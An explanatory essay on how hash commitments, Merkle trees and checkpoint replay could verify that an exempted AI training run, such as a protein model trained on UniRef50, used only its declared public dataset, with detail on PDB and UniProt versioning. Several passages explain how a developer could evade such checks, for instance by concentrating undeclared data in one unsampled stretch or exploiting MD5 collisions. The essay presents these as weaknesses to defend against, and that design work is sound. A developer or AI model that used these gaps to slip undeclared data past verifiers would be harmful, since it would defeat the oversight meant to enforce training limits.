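# Hash commitments to public scientific datasets in declared AI training runs

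## What the verifier has to establish about a declared training run

A hash commitment to a dataset is a short cryptographic fingerprint that a developer computes from the data and gives to an outside party before training begins. Changing a single bit of the data changes the fingerprint, so the developer cannot secretly substitute other data later. Such commitments could help enforce a limit on AI training. Suppose a law or treaty caps the computation used to train a model but exempts scientific models that learn only from well-known public data, such as protein sequences or weather records. A developer that wants the exemption declares the run's code, purpose and exact dataset in advance, identifying the dataset by its hash. The verifier, the inspector or agency that checks the declaration, then has to establish that the run used that dataset and no other data.

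### Limits on training, and the exemptions from them

Caps of this kind exist mostly as drafts. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs, and bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, while those below 10²² need neither. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10²³. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach 10²² FLOP in roughly a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures.

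These ceilings are low. The Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than legislation does. A lower ceiling covers more scientific models as well as chatbots, so more depends on the exemptions.

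The MIRI draft has two kinds of exemption. Its central technical body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a run in the monitored band. A separate article leaves application-specific research unrestricted, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Neither provision depends on whether the data are public, though an exemption for public scientific datasets would fit easily under the first.

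Under the draft, the developer reports all its training code and data before starting, and the technical body's staff examine them under supervision. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The technical body may also request checkpoints and have declared workloads rerun. The articles on training and chip use do not provide for dataset hashes.

Governments have agreed to much less. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communication. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the two presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither step limits training. No agreement in force seems to check training data by hash,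 so the method has to be judged as a proposal.

### How a training run turns data into weights

As a running example, suppose a developer declares a training run for a protein language model, a program that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. The developer names UniRef50 release 2026_01 as its only training data. This is a dated public collection with one representative sequence for each group of similar ones. The run will take 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, it would fall in the monitored band, and a carve-out for protein science could give it a presumption of approval.

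The model itself is a very long list of numbers, its weights. At the start these hold random values, which a program generates from a seed, a short number that reproduces the same "random" choices whenever anyone reuses it. Software then turns the protein sequences into training examples: it writes amino acids as numbers, cuts long sequences to length and hides some positions. The model receives the examples in groups, or batches. For each batch the software measures how badly the model guesses the hidden amino acids, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. That shift is one update. In symbols,

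Wₜ₊₁ = U(Wₜ, Bₜ, M),

where Wₜ stands for the weights after t updates, Bₜ for the next batch, and M for the settings of the run, such as the size of each shift. A large run makes many thousands of updates. Every so often the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and large runs do this routinely whether or not anyone plans to inspect them.

Two honest computations of one training step from the same weights, batch and settings produce the same new weights, apart from a small difference caused by hardware and software, called the reproduction error. The starting weights, the settings and the ordered batches therefore almost completely determine the final weights. However, nobody can recover the list of batches from the finished model.

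### That the data were used, and that nothing else was

The developer's declaration makes two claims: that the model learned from UniRef50, and that it learned from nothing else.

Evidence that the run used UniRef50 is fairly easy to gather. A model tends to do better on examples it has just trained on than on comparable ones it has never seen, so a verifier can run a sample of the declared sequences through the checkpoints and look for this difference. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, demonstrated such a test on language models. They also explained that it cannot detect undeclared training data, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. A model could pass the test for UniRef50 and still have trained on a large collection of computer code.

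Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make the same objection to memorisation tests, and their system treats "was this sample used?" and "was this sample not used?" as separate queries. Even the second query requires someone to name the sample. The claim that nothing else was used concerns every other text, image and sequence in existence, so no list of queries can cover them all.

To rule out undeclared data, the verifier needs a complete account of the run. If the verifier knows the starting weights, and the declared batches explain every change from there to the final weights, no other data can have contributed. An auditor rules out hidden income in a bank account in much the same way, by reconciling the opening balance, the listed entries and the closing balance. AI verification is less exact, because reproduction error means that the recomputed weights never match the declared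 ones perfectly.

For the exemption, the most important claim is that the developer trained the model on nothing besides the declared data. Models trained only on amino-acid sequences are exempt in large part because those sequences will not teach them to write software or plan a cyberattack. A regulator would hardly mind if the developer skipped a tenth of UniRef50, but it cannot ignore omissions. As Choi and colleagues point out, a developer can replace declared examples with undeclared ones, so that a stretch of training contains the expected number of examples and looks normal.

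### Training transcripts and the formal problem

The idea of checking such an account against the weights goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under this proposal, firmware on AI chips occasionally records a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the ordered data and the checkpoints. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can train on chips the verifier doesn't know about. When an inspector finds a recorded hash on a chip, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights.

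Shavit adapted this from "proof of learning", a scheme in which a developer proves it owns a model by showing that only it can document how the weights were produced. The cheater in that scheme is a thief claiming someone else's model, who has no true transcript and is assumed to have less computing power than the original run used. The regulatory version is harder because the cheater is a developer hiding a forbidden run, who has the true transcript and may be willing to pay for the run twice to avoid being caught. Shavit assumes only that the developer will not cheat if it expects to be caught.

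The dataset commitment derives from one of Shavit's remedies, in which the developer commits to its settings and batches before training starts. Because the developer cannot yet know which weights will result, it cannot tailor a false dataset to fit them. Shavit also suggests starting every run from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, which prevents a developer from passing off a partly trained model as a new one.

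Choi and colleagues then gave the data part of the problem a formal definition, under the name "proof of training data". Let D be the ordered dataset that the developer really used, M the settings, W the final weights and J a witness, meaning whatever evidence the developer saves along the way. A valid protocol has to meet two conditions:

- The verifier accepts the honest report (D, M, J, W) with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
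- For any false report (D′, M′, J′, W) with D′ ≠ D that an adversary could feasibly compute, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The probabilities account for hardware noise and the random choices of the verifier and the adversary. Choi and colleagues use the series of checkpoints as the witness.

The definition requires two properties. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that the declared training would never have produced. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find another dataset that would lead to the same final weights under honest training. Uniqueness fails without rules about how a run may begin, because the developer could declare that the finished weights were its random starting point and that no training took place.

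A government that routinely checked declarations by rerunning the whole of training would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it inspected. Choi and colleagues want a check that costs far less, and they accept that it will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. Their tools, which they call heuristic, are meant to catch substantial deviations. Missing small differences may be tolerable for the protein model, since a developer would presumably need a great deal of undeclared text to turn it into a general-purpose system. But the tools would be a poor defence against somebody who wanted to plant one small, specific behaviour.

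### What changes when the data are public

Both papers were written with commercial language models in mind, and the developers of those models guard their data closely. To protect that data, Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The developer at first hands over only hashes, then reveals the real data, settings and checkpoints inside the cluster. The checks run there, and only the results leave. Choi and colleagues list confidentiality as one of the significant obstacles to using their protocol.

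Using UniRef50 avoids much of this difficulty, because the verifier can download the release, compute the hash without the developer's help and keep the full dataset on its own machines. It can read the records and judge what a model might learn from them. If the developer discloses the software that prepares the training examples, the verifier can also rebuild the examples. Only the weights and the rest of the code may still need to be kept secret, so a trusted cluster would remain useful for replay, which means recomputing a stretch of training from one checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next.

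Holding the dataset does not by itself connect it to the model. Four links lie between the public archive and the final weights, and each needs its own check:

1. From the archive to the committed files. Do the files behind the developer's hash match what the archive published as release 2026_01, or did the developer hash an altered copy?
2. From the files to the training examples. Did the preparation software only select, cut and encode the published sequences, or did it add material of its own?
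3. From the examples to their order. Which examples went into which batch, and did the developer fix that order in advance? A free choice of order is a means of cheating, because a careful arrangement of genuine data can steer the weights.
4. From the ordered examples to the final weights. Did these batches, applied to the declared starting weights by the declared code, produce this model, with no other updates in between?

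An early break in the chain undermines every later step. For example, if the developer committed to an altered copy of UniRef50, a flawless replay would prove only that the developer trained the model on that copy.

### How many random checks are enough

Most of these links involve far too many items for a verifier to examine each by expensive means, so it has to sample. Let q be the fraction of items with a fault. A single random check misses the fault with probability 1 − q, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one faulty item is therefore

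1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If a fraction q of the items is faulty, k random checks will find at least one faulty item with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With a fault in 0.1% of items, 3,200 checks give a probability of about 96%. With a fault in 1% of items, 320 checks give the same result. To reach probability P, the verifier needs k ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q), or about 4,600 checks for 99% confidence against a 0.1% fault. The total number of items does not enter the formula, so sampling looks attractive for large datasets.

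Shavit uses a formula of the same form to calculate how many chips an inspector must examine to catch an undeclared run. In this version, q is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip recorded its weights during the inspection period. If the owner has 100,000 chips, Shavit estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the protein model in the example) requires about 24,300 chip inspections a year. A run about thirty times larger requires only 771 because it occupies more chips.

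The formula holds under two conditions. First, the verifier must choose its checks at random after the developer has committed, since a developer that knew the choice beforehand would keep those items free of faults. Second, each check must detect any fault in the item it examines, which is a safe assumption when comparing hashes but less safe when comparing weights that never match exactly.

Sampling is likely to miss rare faults. If one record among 50 million is false, 3,200 checks have about a 1 in 15,600 chance of finding it. The developer can also influence q by choosing where to put undeclared data. If a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the verifier replays 30 at random, the verifier has about a 96% chance of detecting undeclared data spread across 100 stretches. If the developer put all of it in one stretch, the chance would drop to 3%, unless something else about that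 stretch drew the verifier's attention.

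## Turning a public dataset into a commitment

Two files labelled "UniRef50 release 2026_01" can differ in thousands of records because of a broken download, a later correction or a deliberate substitution, so the name alone does not identify the data. The first link in the chain therefore needs a value that anyone can compute from the data, and the developer must not be able to produce two different datasets with the same value.

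### What a hash function has to guarantee

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a value of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common choice, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is one protein sequence or a whole archive. There are far more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share a hash. The function is secure if nobody can find them. Stevens, in *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks*, defines three properties:

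- Preimage resistance: given only a hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash.

A developer that wants to replace UniRef50 has to find a second preimage, because the archive has already fixed one of the two inputs. Finding a collision is easier, since the attacker chooses both inputs. With an n-bit hash, blind guessing finds a second preimage after about 2ⁿ attempts but a collision after only about 2^(n/2), for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. For SHA-256 the figures are 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹²⁸, both far more attempts than anyone could make.

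In cryptography, a binding commitment prevents the developer from later presenting a different dataset that fits it. A hiding commitment also keeps outsiders from learning anything about the data. A collision-resistant hash is binding because the developer cannot feasibly prepare two datasets with the same hash and later reveal whichever suits it.

A plain hash does not hide data that other people can guess. Anyone who suspects that a developer used UniRef50 can hash UniRef50 and compare. Developers who want to keep their data secret therefore add a long random number to the input and disclose it only when they reveal the data. For public data, the exemption requires only that the hash be binding, meaning that the developer cannot later substitute a different dataset. Adding a secret random number would prevent the verifier from computing the hash independently.

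### One hash, a list of hashes or a tree

The developer could hash the whole archive as one file, which makes the commitment only 32 bytes long. However, a mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong, and checking one record requires hashing the whole archive.

An archive that distributes many files can instead publish a list with one hash per file. The verifier can then check files separately and find the faulty ones, but the list grows with the archive. At 32 bytes per record, the list would take up 7.9 megabytes for the 246,905 entries of the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of three-dimensional molecular structures. It would be 1.9 gigabytes for the 60,315,044 clusters of UniRef50. Hashing the list produces a short commitment again, but anyone checking a single record against that commitment needs the entire list.

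A Merkle tree keeps the commitment short and makes single records cheap to check. Take a dataset of four records, r₁ to r₄, and let H be the hash function and | mean "followed by". The developer first hashes each record:

a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃), d = H(r₄)

It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

e = H(a | b), f = H(c | d)

Finally it hashes those two values together:

root = H(e | f)

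The root is the commitment. To show that r₃ belongs to the dataset, the developer supplies r₃ and a membership proof consisting of d and e. The verifier computes c from r₃, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f, and compares the result with the published root. A false r₃ could pass only if the developer had found a collision somewhere along that path. Practical designs add a rule for an odd number of records. They also put different markers in front of records and pairs of hashes, so that nobody can present an inner hash as a record.

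Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to the proof. A proof for the PDB needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. UniRef50 has about 244 times as many records, yet its proofs need at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

The complete binary tree for UniRef50 would take up about 3.9 gigabytes. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, points out that giving each node four children instead of two saves about a third of the storage. But it also makes the proofs longer, and for UniRef50 they would go from 26 hashes to 39.

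A verifier with its own copy of UniRef50 could manage with a single hash instead of a tree. Choi and colleagues suggest a tree so that a developer can reveal only the records that the verifier has to see, but public records don't need to be withheld. A tree still helps when the checking equipment can store little more than the root, as might be true of a small device inside a trusted cluster. It also helps when an honest developer's root doesn't match the verifier's. The two sides can compare their trees from the top, follow the branch that differs, and reach a single faulty record in UniRef50 after 26 steps.

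### Showing that a record is absent

A developer can also use a Merkle tree to prove that the dataset lacks a record, provided that the tree's builder sorted the records first, for example by accession code, the permanent identifier that an archive gives each entry. To show that entry L is missing, the developer supplies membership proofs for K and M. The sequence of left and right turns in each proof gives the record's position. If K and M are next to each other, a sorted tree has no place for L. For UniRef50, the two proofs contain at most 52 hashes (1,664 bytes), and usually fewer because neighbours share most of their path.

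This works only if the leaves are sorted. A builder that put L out of order could still produce valid proofs for K and M, making L appear to be absent. With confidential data, the verifier would need further evidence that the tree is sorted, but anyone can check this for public data by rebuilding the tree.

Proofs of absence would be useful if the exemption required developers to leave something out, such as the proteins of certain dangerous viruses. But each proof excludes only an exact record, and another record may contain much the same information. In a tree sorted by accession code, the same protein could appear under another code. In a tree sorted by the hash of each sequence, changing one amino acid would move the sequence to a different place, so proving the original absent would not rule out the altered version.

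### Agreeing on the exact bytes

A hash depends on every bit of a file, and many of those bits have no scientific meaning. Compressing the same file with different settings gives different results. The gzip format can also store the original file's name and modification time. A database may export the same records in a new order, break sequences into lines of 80 letters instead of 60, or put the date in a header. Any of these differences would make an honest developer fail the check. The parties therefore need a canonical form, an agreed way of writing each record byte for byte.

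Genomics researchers have worked on this problem for years, for reasons unrelated to AI. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), a standards organisation, developed refget, which identifies a biological sequence by its hash. *Refget* (Yates, Adams and colleagues, 2021) explains that one human chromosome can be called "chr1", "1" or "CM000663.2", depending on who supplies it. Refget software strips whitespace and restricts the sequence to the letters A to Z before hashing, so line breaks and labels don't affect the hash.

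Records with more structure need more rules. Programs can write the same genetic variant in many ways in JSON, a widely used text format, so GA4GH's *Computed Identifiers* prescribes a single version for hashing. GA4GH's *Architectural Decision Record* explains that the developers of the standard for collections even had to decide whether to hash the prefixes attached to some identifiers, because including them changes the hash.

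That standard, GA4GH's *Refget Sequence Collections v1.0.0*, comes closest to what the protein developer needs. It covers any set of sequences, including all the proteins of an organism. The software arranges the collection as parallel lists, chiefly the sequences' names and their refget hashes. It writes each list in canonical JSON and hashes it, then puts those hashes into another canonical JSON object and hashes that to get the collection's identifier. Nathan Sheffield, one of the project's leaders, told GA4GH's science writer Jaclyn Estrin that anyone can compute these identifiers, so naming does not depend on a central authority. He contrasted them with labels such as "hg38", which people apply to human genomes that differ in subtle but important ways.

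The top-level hash changes if the sequences appear in a different order. GA4GH also defines an optional hash of the sorted sequence list, which ignores order. For the exemption, the sorted version is enough to check whether the developer has the right sequences, and the developer can commit to the training order separately. The standard also includes a comparison service that reports how many names, lengths and sequences two collections share. In one sample result, collections of 195 and 25 sequences share 25 names and 25 lengths but no sequences.

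The standard would need adapting before a verifier could rely on it. All the sequence hashes sit in one long list, so proving that a single sequence belongs to UniRef50 would mean sending more than 2 gigabytes. A Merkle tree over the same refget hashes would solve that. GA4GH also deliberately leaves some information out of the hash, such as the uploader's name, because it should not affect the collection's identity. But a free-text field outside the hash can hold any text, and a developer could train on it without changing the commitment. To prevent this, the training software should read only the canonical records covered by the hash.

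### Download checksums and security commitments

Archives often publish hashes beside their files so that users can detect a damaged download. Even a weak hash function catches nearly all accidental damage, but a security commitment has to withstand someone who is looking for two files with the same hash.

A test by Yates and colleagues illustrates the difference. They applied refget's preferred hash to a database of about a billion proteins and found no collisions, but the chance of an accidental collision was only about 1 in 10⁴⁰. With MD5, an older 128-bit function that many checksums still use, the chance would have been about 1 in 10²¹, even though cryptographers have long known how to produce MD5 collisions on purpose. Refget supports MD5 only for compatibility with an existing file format.

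Attackers have used MD5 collisions in practice. Around 2010, the Flame malware spread through an Iranian government network disguised as a Windows update. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge the certificate that made their update server look genuine, according to Ars Technica's *Recent advances push Big Tech closer to the Q-Day danger zone* (2026).

Finding a second preimage for MD5 remains infeasible. The first preimage attack on the full function needed about 2¹²³ operations, compared with 2¹²⁸ for blind guessing. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) improved on earlier attacks of this kind in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, but did not make them practical. A very long file gives an attacker more targets, but finding a second preimage for a single 17-gigabyte file would still take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ operations.

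How much MD5's weakness matters depends on who created the data. If the developer had no part in making an archive, even an MD5 hash makes it very hard to substitute other data. But public archives accept contributions from researchers, who could include the developer. The developer could prepare two records with the same MD5 hash, submit the harmless one and train on the other. MD5 would be worse still for files the developer produces itself, such as preprocessed training examples, because it controls every byte. Using SHA-256 from the start takes almost no extra effort and removes the need to investigate who contributed what.

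SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers measure its safety margin by attacking shortened versions. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes a collision that took 1.2 hours to find on 64 processor threads. In *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the work needed for a 36-step collision to 2⁵⁸ operations, which is within practical reach. Their 38-step attack would take about 2¹⁰⁴ operations, and their method stops working for SHA-256 at 39 steps. Guo and colleagues extended preimage attacks to 47 steps, but these are also theoretical. The full function still has a considerable safety margin, though the attacks are improving.

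In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they wrote that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built from hash functions such as SHA-256, which suggests that the weaknesses are elsewhere. Some uncertainty remains because SLH-DSA does not need collision resistance, which a dataset commitment relies on. A cautious verifier could ask for two roots, one using SHA-256 and one using SHA-3, a standard hash function with a different internal design. To cheat, a developer would then need two datasets that collide under both.

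The length of the hash also matters. Refget's preferred hash is SHA-512 cut to 24 bytes, so finding a collision takes about 2⁹⁶ operations. That is ample for naming sequences, but US federal standards generally treat 2¹¹² as a minimum, and a government trying to evade a treaty is a more determined opponent than most. The full hash is only 40 bytes longer.

### Who computes the root, and when

If the developer supplies both the data and the root, a match between them shows only that its hashing software works. Someone else has to compute the root from the archive's own copy.

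The archive is in the best position to do this, since it knows what it released. It can attach a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Berghoff treats signatures as indispensable for sealing a hash tree, and adds that users need a trustworthy way to know whose key it is. With a signed root, the verifier can download the data from anywhere, even from the developer. However, scientific archives have not agreed to help enforce arms-control agreements, and some may decline.

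The verifier could also download the release and compute the root itself, which is enough for a domestic regulator. Under a treaty between rivals, each side might suspect the other of having altered its copy, so it would be better for several institutions in different countries to keep mirrors of the archive and sign the root independently. Once they agree on a canonical form, they only have to compare their 32-byte roots.

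Disputes over a model may arise years after its training, when the original signature may no longer be secure. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to replace signature algorithms that a quantum computer could break. A new signing scheme for dataset roots has no old equipment to support, so it could use the replacements from the start.

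Signed roots should also go into a public append-only log, where the operator can add entries but cannot remove any without leaving evidence. The log is itself a Merkle tree, so a short proof can show that today's version contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. For datasets, a log would reveal whether an archive had signed two different roots for one release, through error or under pressure, and would make backdating difficult. Independent monitors would still have to compare the logs they see, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

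The developer should log its own commitment before training starts, so that it cannot fit the declaration to the finished weights. Shavit proposed this safeguard, and Choi and colleagues strengthen it by deriving the run's seed from the hashes of the data. A developer might also log twenty commitments and later pick the most convenient one, so the verifier should accept only one entry for each declared run. Requiring a dataset release that is already a few years old would also help, because the developer would have had less opportunity to plant records in it.

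### Extending the commitment to the training run

Even a correct, signed root is not evidence that the run used UniRef50, let alone that it used nothing else. To provide that evidence, the developer also has to commit to a record of the training.

Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, designed an early scheme of this kind. Its hash tree covers a numbered list with the hash of every training item, the network's design, the training method and its seeds, the order in which the run used the items, and the starting weights. It also includes checkpoints, which allow partial checks that require less computation. The verifier confirms the signature and the hashes, then recomputes either the whole run or randomly selected stretches between checkpoints.

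The scheme was meant to expose poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. Berghoff stresses that even a complete check shows only which data the training used, and that someone must still examine the data for harmful content. Public archives make this easier because outside scientists can examine them too.

The scheme assumes that recomputing a stretch of training gives exactly the declared weights. Reproduction error often prevents this, and hashes cannot reveal a near match, because two almost identical sets of weights have hashes that look unrelated. The verifier therefore has to obtain the weights themselves and decide how large a difference to tolerate.

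A random selection of stretches can also miss a falsified one. Berghoff explains that a developer can hide a large amount of undeclared data in a single stretch by lying about how many updates it contained. The false number still gets a valid membership proof in the tree, so the verifier can be sure of exposing it only by recomputing that stretch.

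## How the Protein Data Bank and UniProt are versioned

A root identifies a dataset only while someone still has the exact records it was computed from. Developers of protein models rely mainly on two public archives, the PDB for three-dimensional structures and UniProt for sequences, and both change throughout the year. The PDB's managers replace files every week and preserve a full copy once a year. UniProt publishes numbered releases, and consecutive releases can differ by tens of millions of records.

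### What a PDB entry contains

Each PDB entry describes one experimentally determined structure, usually of a protein. The main file lists the atoms and their positions, the sequence of each chain, and the chemistry of any smaller molecules bound to the structure. It also gives the entry's title, authors and source publication. Separate files contain a validation report and the measurements behind the structure, such as X-ray data.

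The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), the partnership that runs the archive, distributes each structure's coordinates in up to three formats, so one structure can have three different hashes. *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* (Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the oldest format is being phased out because it follows the layout of 80-column punch cards and has no room for very large structures or for newer, longer identifiers. The master format, PDBx/mmCIF, is a text format with a dictionary that defines every field. A commitment should use the mmCIF files, since every entry has one.

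### Weekly updates and missing versions

The Protein Data Bank releases new and modified files every Wednesday at 00:00 UTC. Since October 2017, wwPDB has also given each entry a two-part version number. According to wwPDB's *PDB Versioned Archive*, a change to the coordinates, a chain's sequence or the chemical description raises the major number, and any other change, such as a corrected citation, raises the minor number. An entry might go from version 1-0 to 1-1 and then to 2-0. Each file includes a revision history that records these changes.

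Major changes can alter what a model learns. *Improving SARS-CoV-2 structures* describes one such change in entry 6vyo, a structure from the virus that causes COVID-19, where version 2.0 replaced a zinc atom with chloride. Depositors once had to withdraw an entry and obtain a new code to make such a correction. Now they can replace the coordinates under the same code, so a list of PDB codes no longer identifies a dataset.

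Neither of wwPDB's archives keeps every version of an entry. The main archive contains only the latest version, while the versioned archive contains only the latest minor revision of each major version. *PDB Entry Versioning* (2019), from wwPDB's Japanese member PDBj, confirms that wwPDB does not keep the intermediate minor versions.

Suppose a developer downloads version 1-1 of an entry in March. In May, wwPDB corrects the citation and issues version 1-2, which replaces 1-1 in both archives. A hash of the March copy will then match no file in either archive. A copy of the whole PDB from an arbitrary week could contain many such files. A verifier that required every file hash to match would reject an honest run, but tolerating mismatches would make it easier for a dishonest developer to hide changes to the data.

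A minor revision does not change the coordinates, sequences or chemistry. A hash of those fields in canonical form would be the same for versions 1-1 and 1-2, so the verifier could check the March copy against 1-2, the version that survives. If the depositor later replaced the coordinates, the versioned archive would still contain 1-2 beside the new 2-0. This check depends on wwPDB having classified each change correctly.

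Changes to the PDB archive will further disrupt file hashes in 2027. wwPDB expects to run out of four-character codes by 2028, so it is moving to 12-character ones, under which 1ABC becomes pdb_00001abc. Feng and colleagues describe a parallel "beta" archive that writes the longer code into the files. The same structure, released on the same Wednesday, therefore has different bytes in the two archives. The beta archive will become the main one in July 2027, and wwPDB then plans to add annotations from other databases. A developer that hashes whole files after that date will commit to more text than before.

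### Annual snapshots

A developer can avoid the missing versions by training on an annual snapshot. The series began in 2005, according to *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026), an announcement from RCSB PDB, the partnership's American member. The snapshot of 1 January 2026 has 246,905 structures with their experimental data and takes up 1,583 gigabytes. wwPDB sometimes takes extra snapshots after large clean-ups. One such clean-up, described in the 2022 review *Protein Data Bank*, standardised atom names and other details in more than 14,000 structures that contain carbohydrates.

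A developer that trains on a snapshot misses the data added after it. By 18 February 2026, seven weekly updates after the snapshot, PDBj counted 249,524 entries, a net gain of about 374 a week. At that rate, a developer that used the January snapshot in late December would miss about 19,000 structures, or 7% of the archive by then. That seems a small loss in exchange for a dataset that anyone can find again.

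Servers in the United States and Japan both host the snapshots, so a verifier can compare two copies. wwPDB also has an associate member in China. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side could ask an institution on its own territory to compute the root. RCSB PDB's announcement lists the snapshot's size and number of entries but no hash, so someone would have to compute the first one.

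### UniProt's three databases

UniProt (Universal Protein Resource) is a collaboration between European, Swiss and American institutes. It produces three databases, so "trained on UniProt" could refer to any of them.

The UniProt Knowledgebase (UniProtKB) combines protein sequences with information about what the proteins do. Expert curators write and review the entries in its smaller part, Swiss-Prot. Software annotates the much larger part, TrEMBL. The UniProt Archive (UniParc) stores every distinct sequence from UniProtKB and many other databases, with links to the source records. The UniProt Reference Clusters (UniRef) group similar sequences and present one for each group. UniProt (2026) gave these totals for release 2026_01, which the developer in the running example declared:

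| Database | Records in release 2026_01 |
|---|---|
| UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot | 574,627 |
| UniProtKB/TrEMBL | 202,556,314 |
| UniParc | 1,049,796,331 |
| UniRef100 | 475,217,233 |
| UniRef90 | 188,848,220 |
| UniRef50 | 60,315,044 |

UniRef100 is more than twice the size of UniProtKB because it also draws on selected UniParc records.

UniProt builds the clusters in stages. UniRef100 merges identical sequences, along with fragments that match part of a longer one. UniRef90 groups the UniRef100 sequences that are at least 90% identical. To build UniRef50, UniProt takes the longest sequence from each UniRef90 cluster, called the seed, and groups the seeds at 50% identity with the program MMseqs2. Since 2013, members of a UniRef90 or UniRef50 cluster have also had to overlap with at least 80% of the seed's length. *Activities at the Universal Protein Resource (UniProt)* describes this rule, which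 UniProt introduced to keep unrelated proteins apart.

Users often see a sequence other than the cluster's seed, because UniProt ranks each cluster's members and chooses a representative. It prefers Swiss-Prot entries to TrEMBL entries and both to UniParc records, then considers how well annotated the entry is, whether it comes from a well-studied organism, and its length. A model trained on the UniRef50 sequence file learns from these representatives. If a curator improves the annotation of another member, that member can become the representative in the next release, changing the training data even though nobody has added or corrected a sequence.

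A verifier probably cannot rebuild a UniRef release from the underlying sequences. *UniRef clusters* reports that UniProt recomputes all clusters once a year and otherwise adds new sequences to existing clusters where possible, so a release depends on earlier releases as well as on the current sequences. The paper predates the switch to MMseqs2, but if the schedule still holds, the verifier needs the file that UniProt published. Cluster identifiers are a poor substitute for the file because UniProt derives them from the clusters' representatives. *UniRef clusters* found that about 98% of identifiers stayed the same from one release to the next. At that rate, about 1.2 million of today's UniRef50 identifiers would change with each release.

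### Releases and checksums

In 2018, UniProt published a new release every four weeks. Its guide to the download directories mentions updates every eight weeks, but the 2026 releases were about 13 weeks apart on average, from 2026_01 on 28 January to 2026_04 on 4 November.

UniProt archives each release when the next one appears, according to a post on its blog (UniProt, 2018). An old answer to *Are old versions of NCBI's nr stored somewhere?*, a thread on the bioinformatics forum Biostars, points to a public directory of previous releases. A regulator that may have to examine a model years later needs more assurance than this, so it should either get a written promise from UniProt to keep the release or store its own copy.

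Each UniProt download directory has a RELEASE.metalink file, which lists the other files with their sizes, hashes and download addresses in Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The hashes are MD5, as in the metalink for the genome annotation tracks of release 2026_04 (UniProt, 2026).

MD5 is vulnerable to collisions, but to exploit this, a contributor to UniProt would have to predict everything that comes before its own records in a huge release file, which would be very difficult. A legal exemption should still use SHA-256, which anyone can compute from the same download. The addresses in the metalink also use FTP, which doesn't protect files from tampering in transit, so the verifier should fetch both the data and the metalink over a secure connection.

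These checksums apply to files exactly as UniProt packages them. DDBJ (2026), a Japanese data centre that mirrors UniProt, lists TrEMBL in three compressed formats of 49, 150 and 185 gigabytes. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, anindya64's *UniRef90* has 188,848,220 records, the same number as release 2026_01, divided among 189 files. None of those files will match UniProt's hash, even if every sequence is correct. A developer that trained on such a copy would need a record-by-record commitment to show that it had the right data.

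### The move to reference proteomes

Between 2025 and 2026 UniProt deliberately removed a large share of its main database. A proteome is the full set of proteins encoded by one genome. Researchers have sequenced some species thousands of times, which produces many nearly identical proteomes. *Escherichia coli* had 1,629 when UniProt's staff reviewed it. Most of these near-copies add little information, and they slow down searches.

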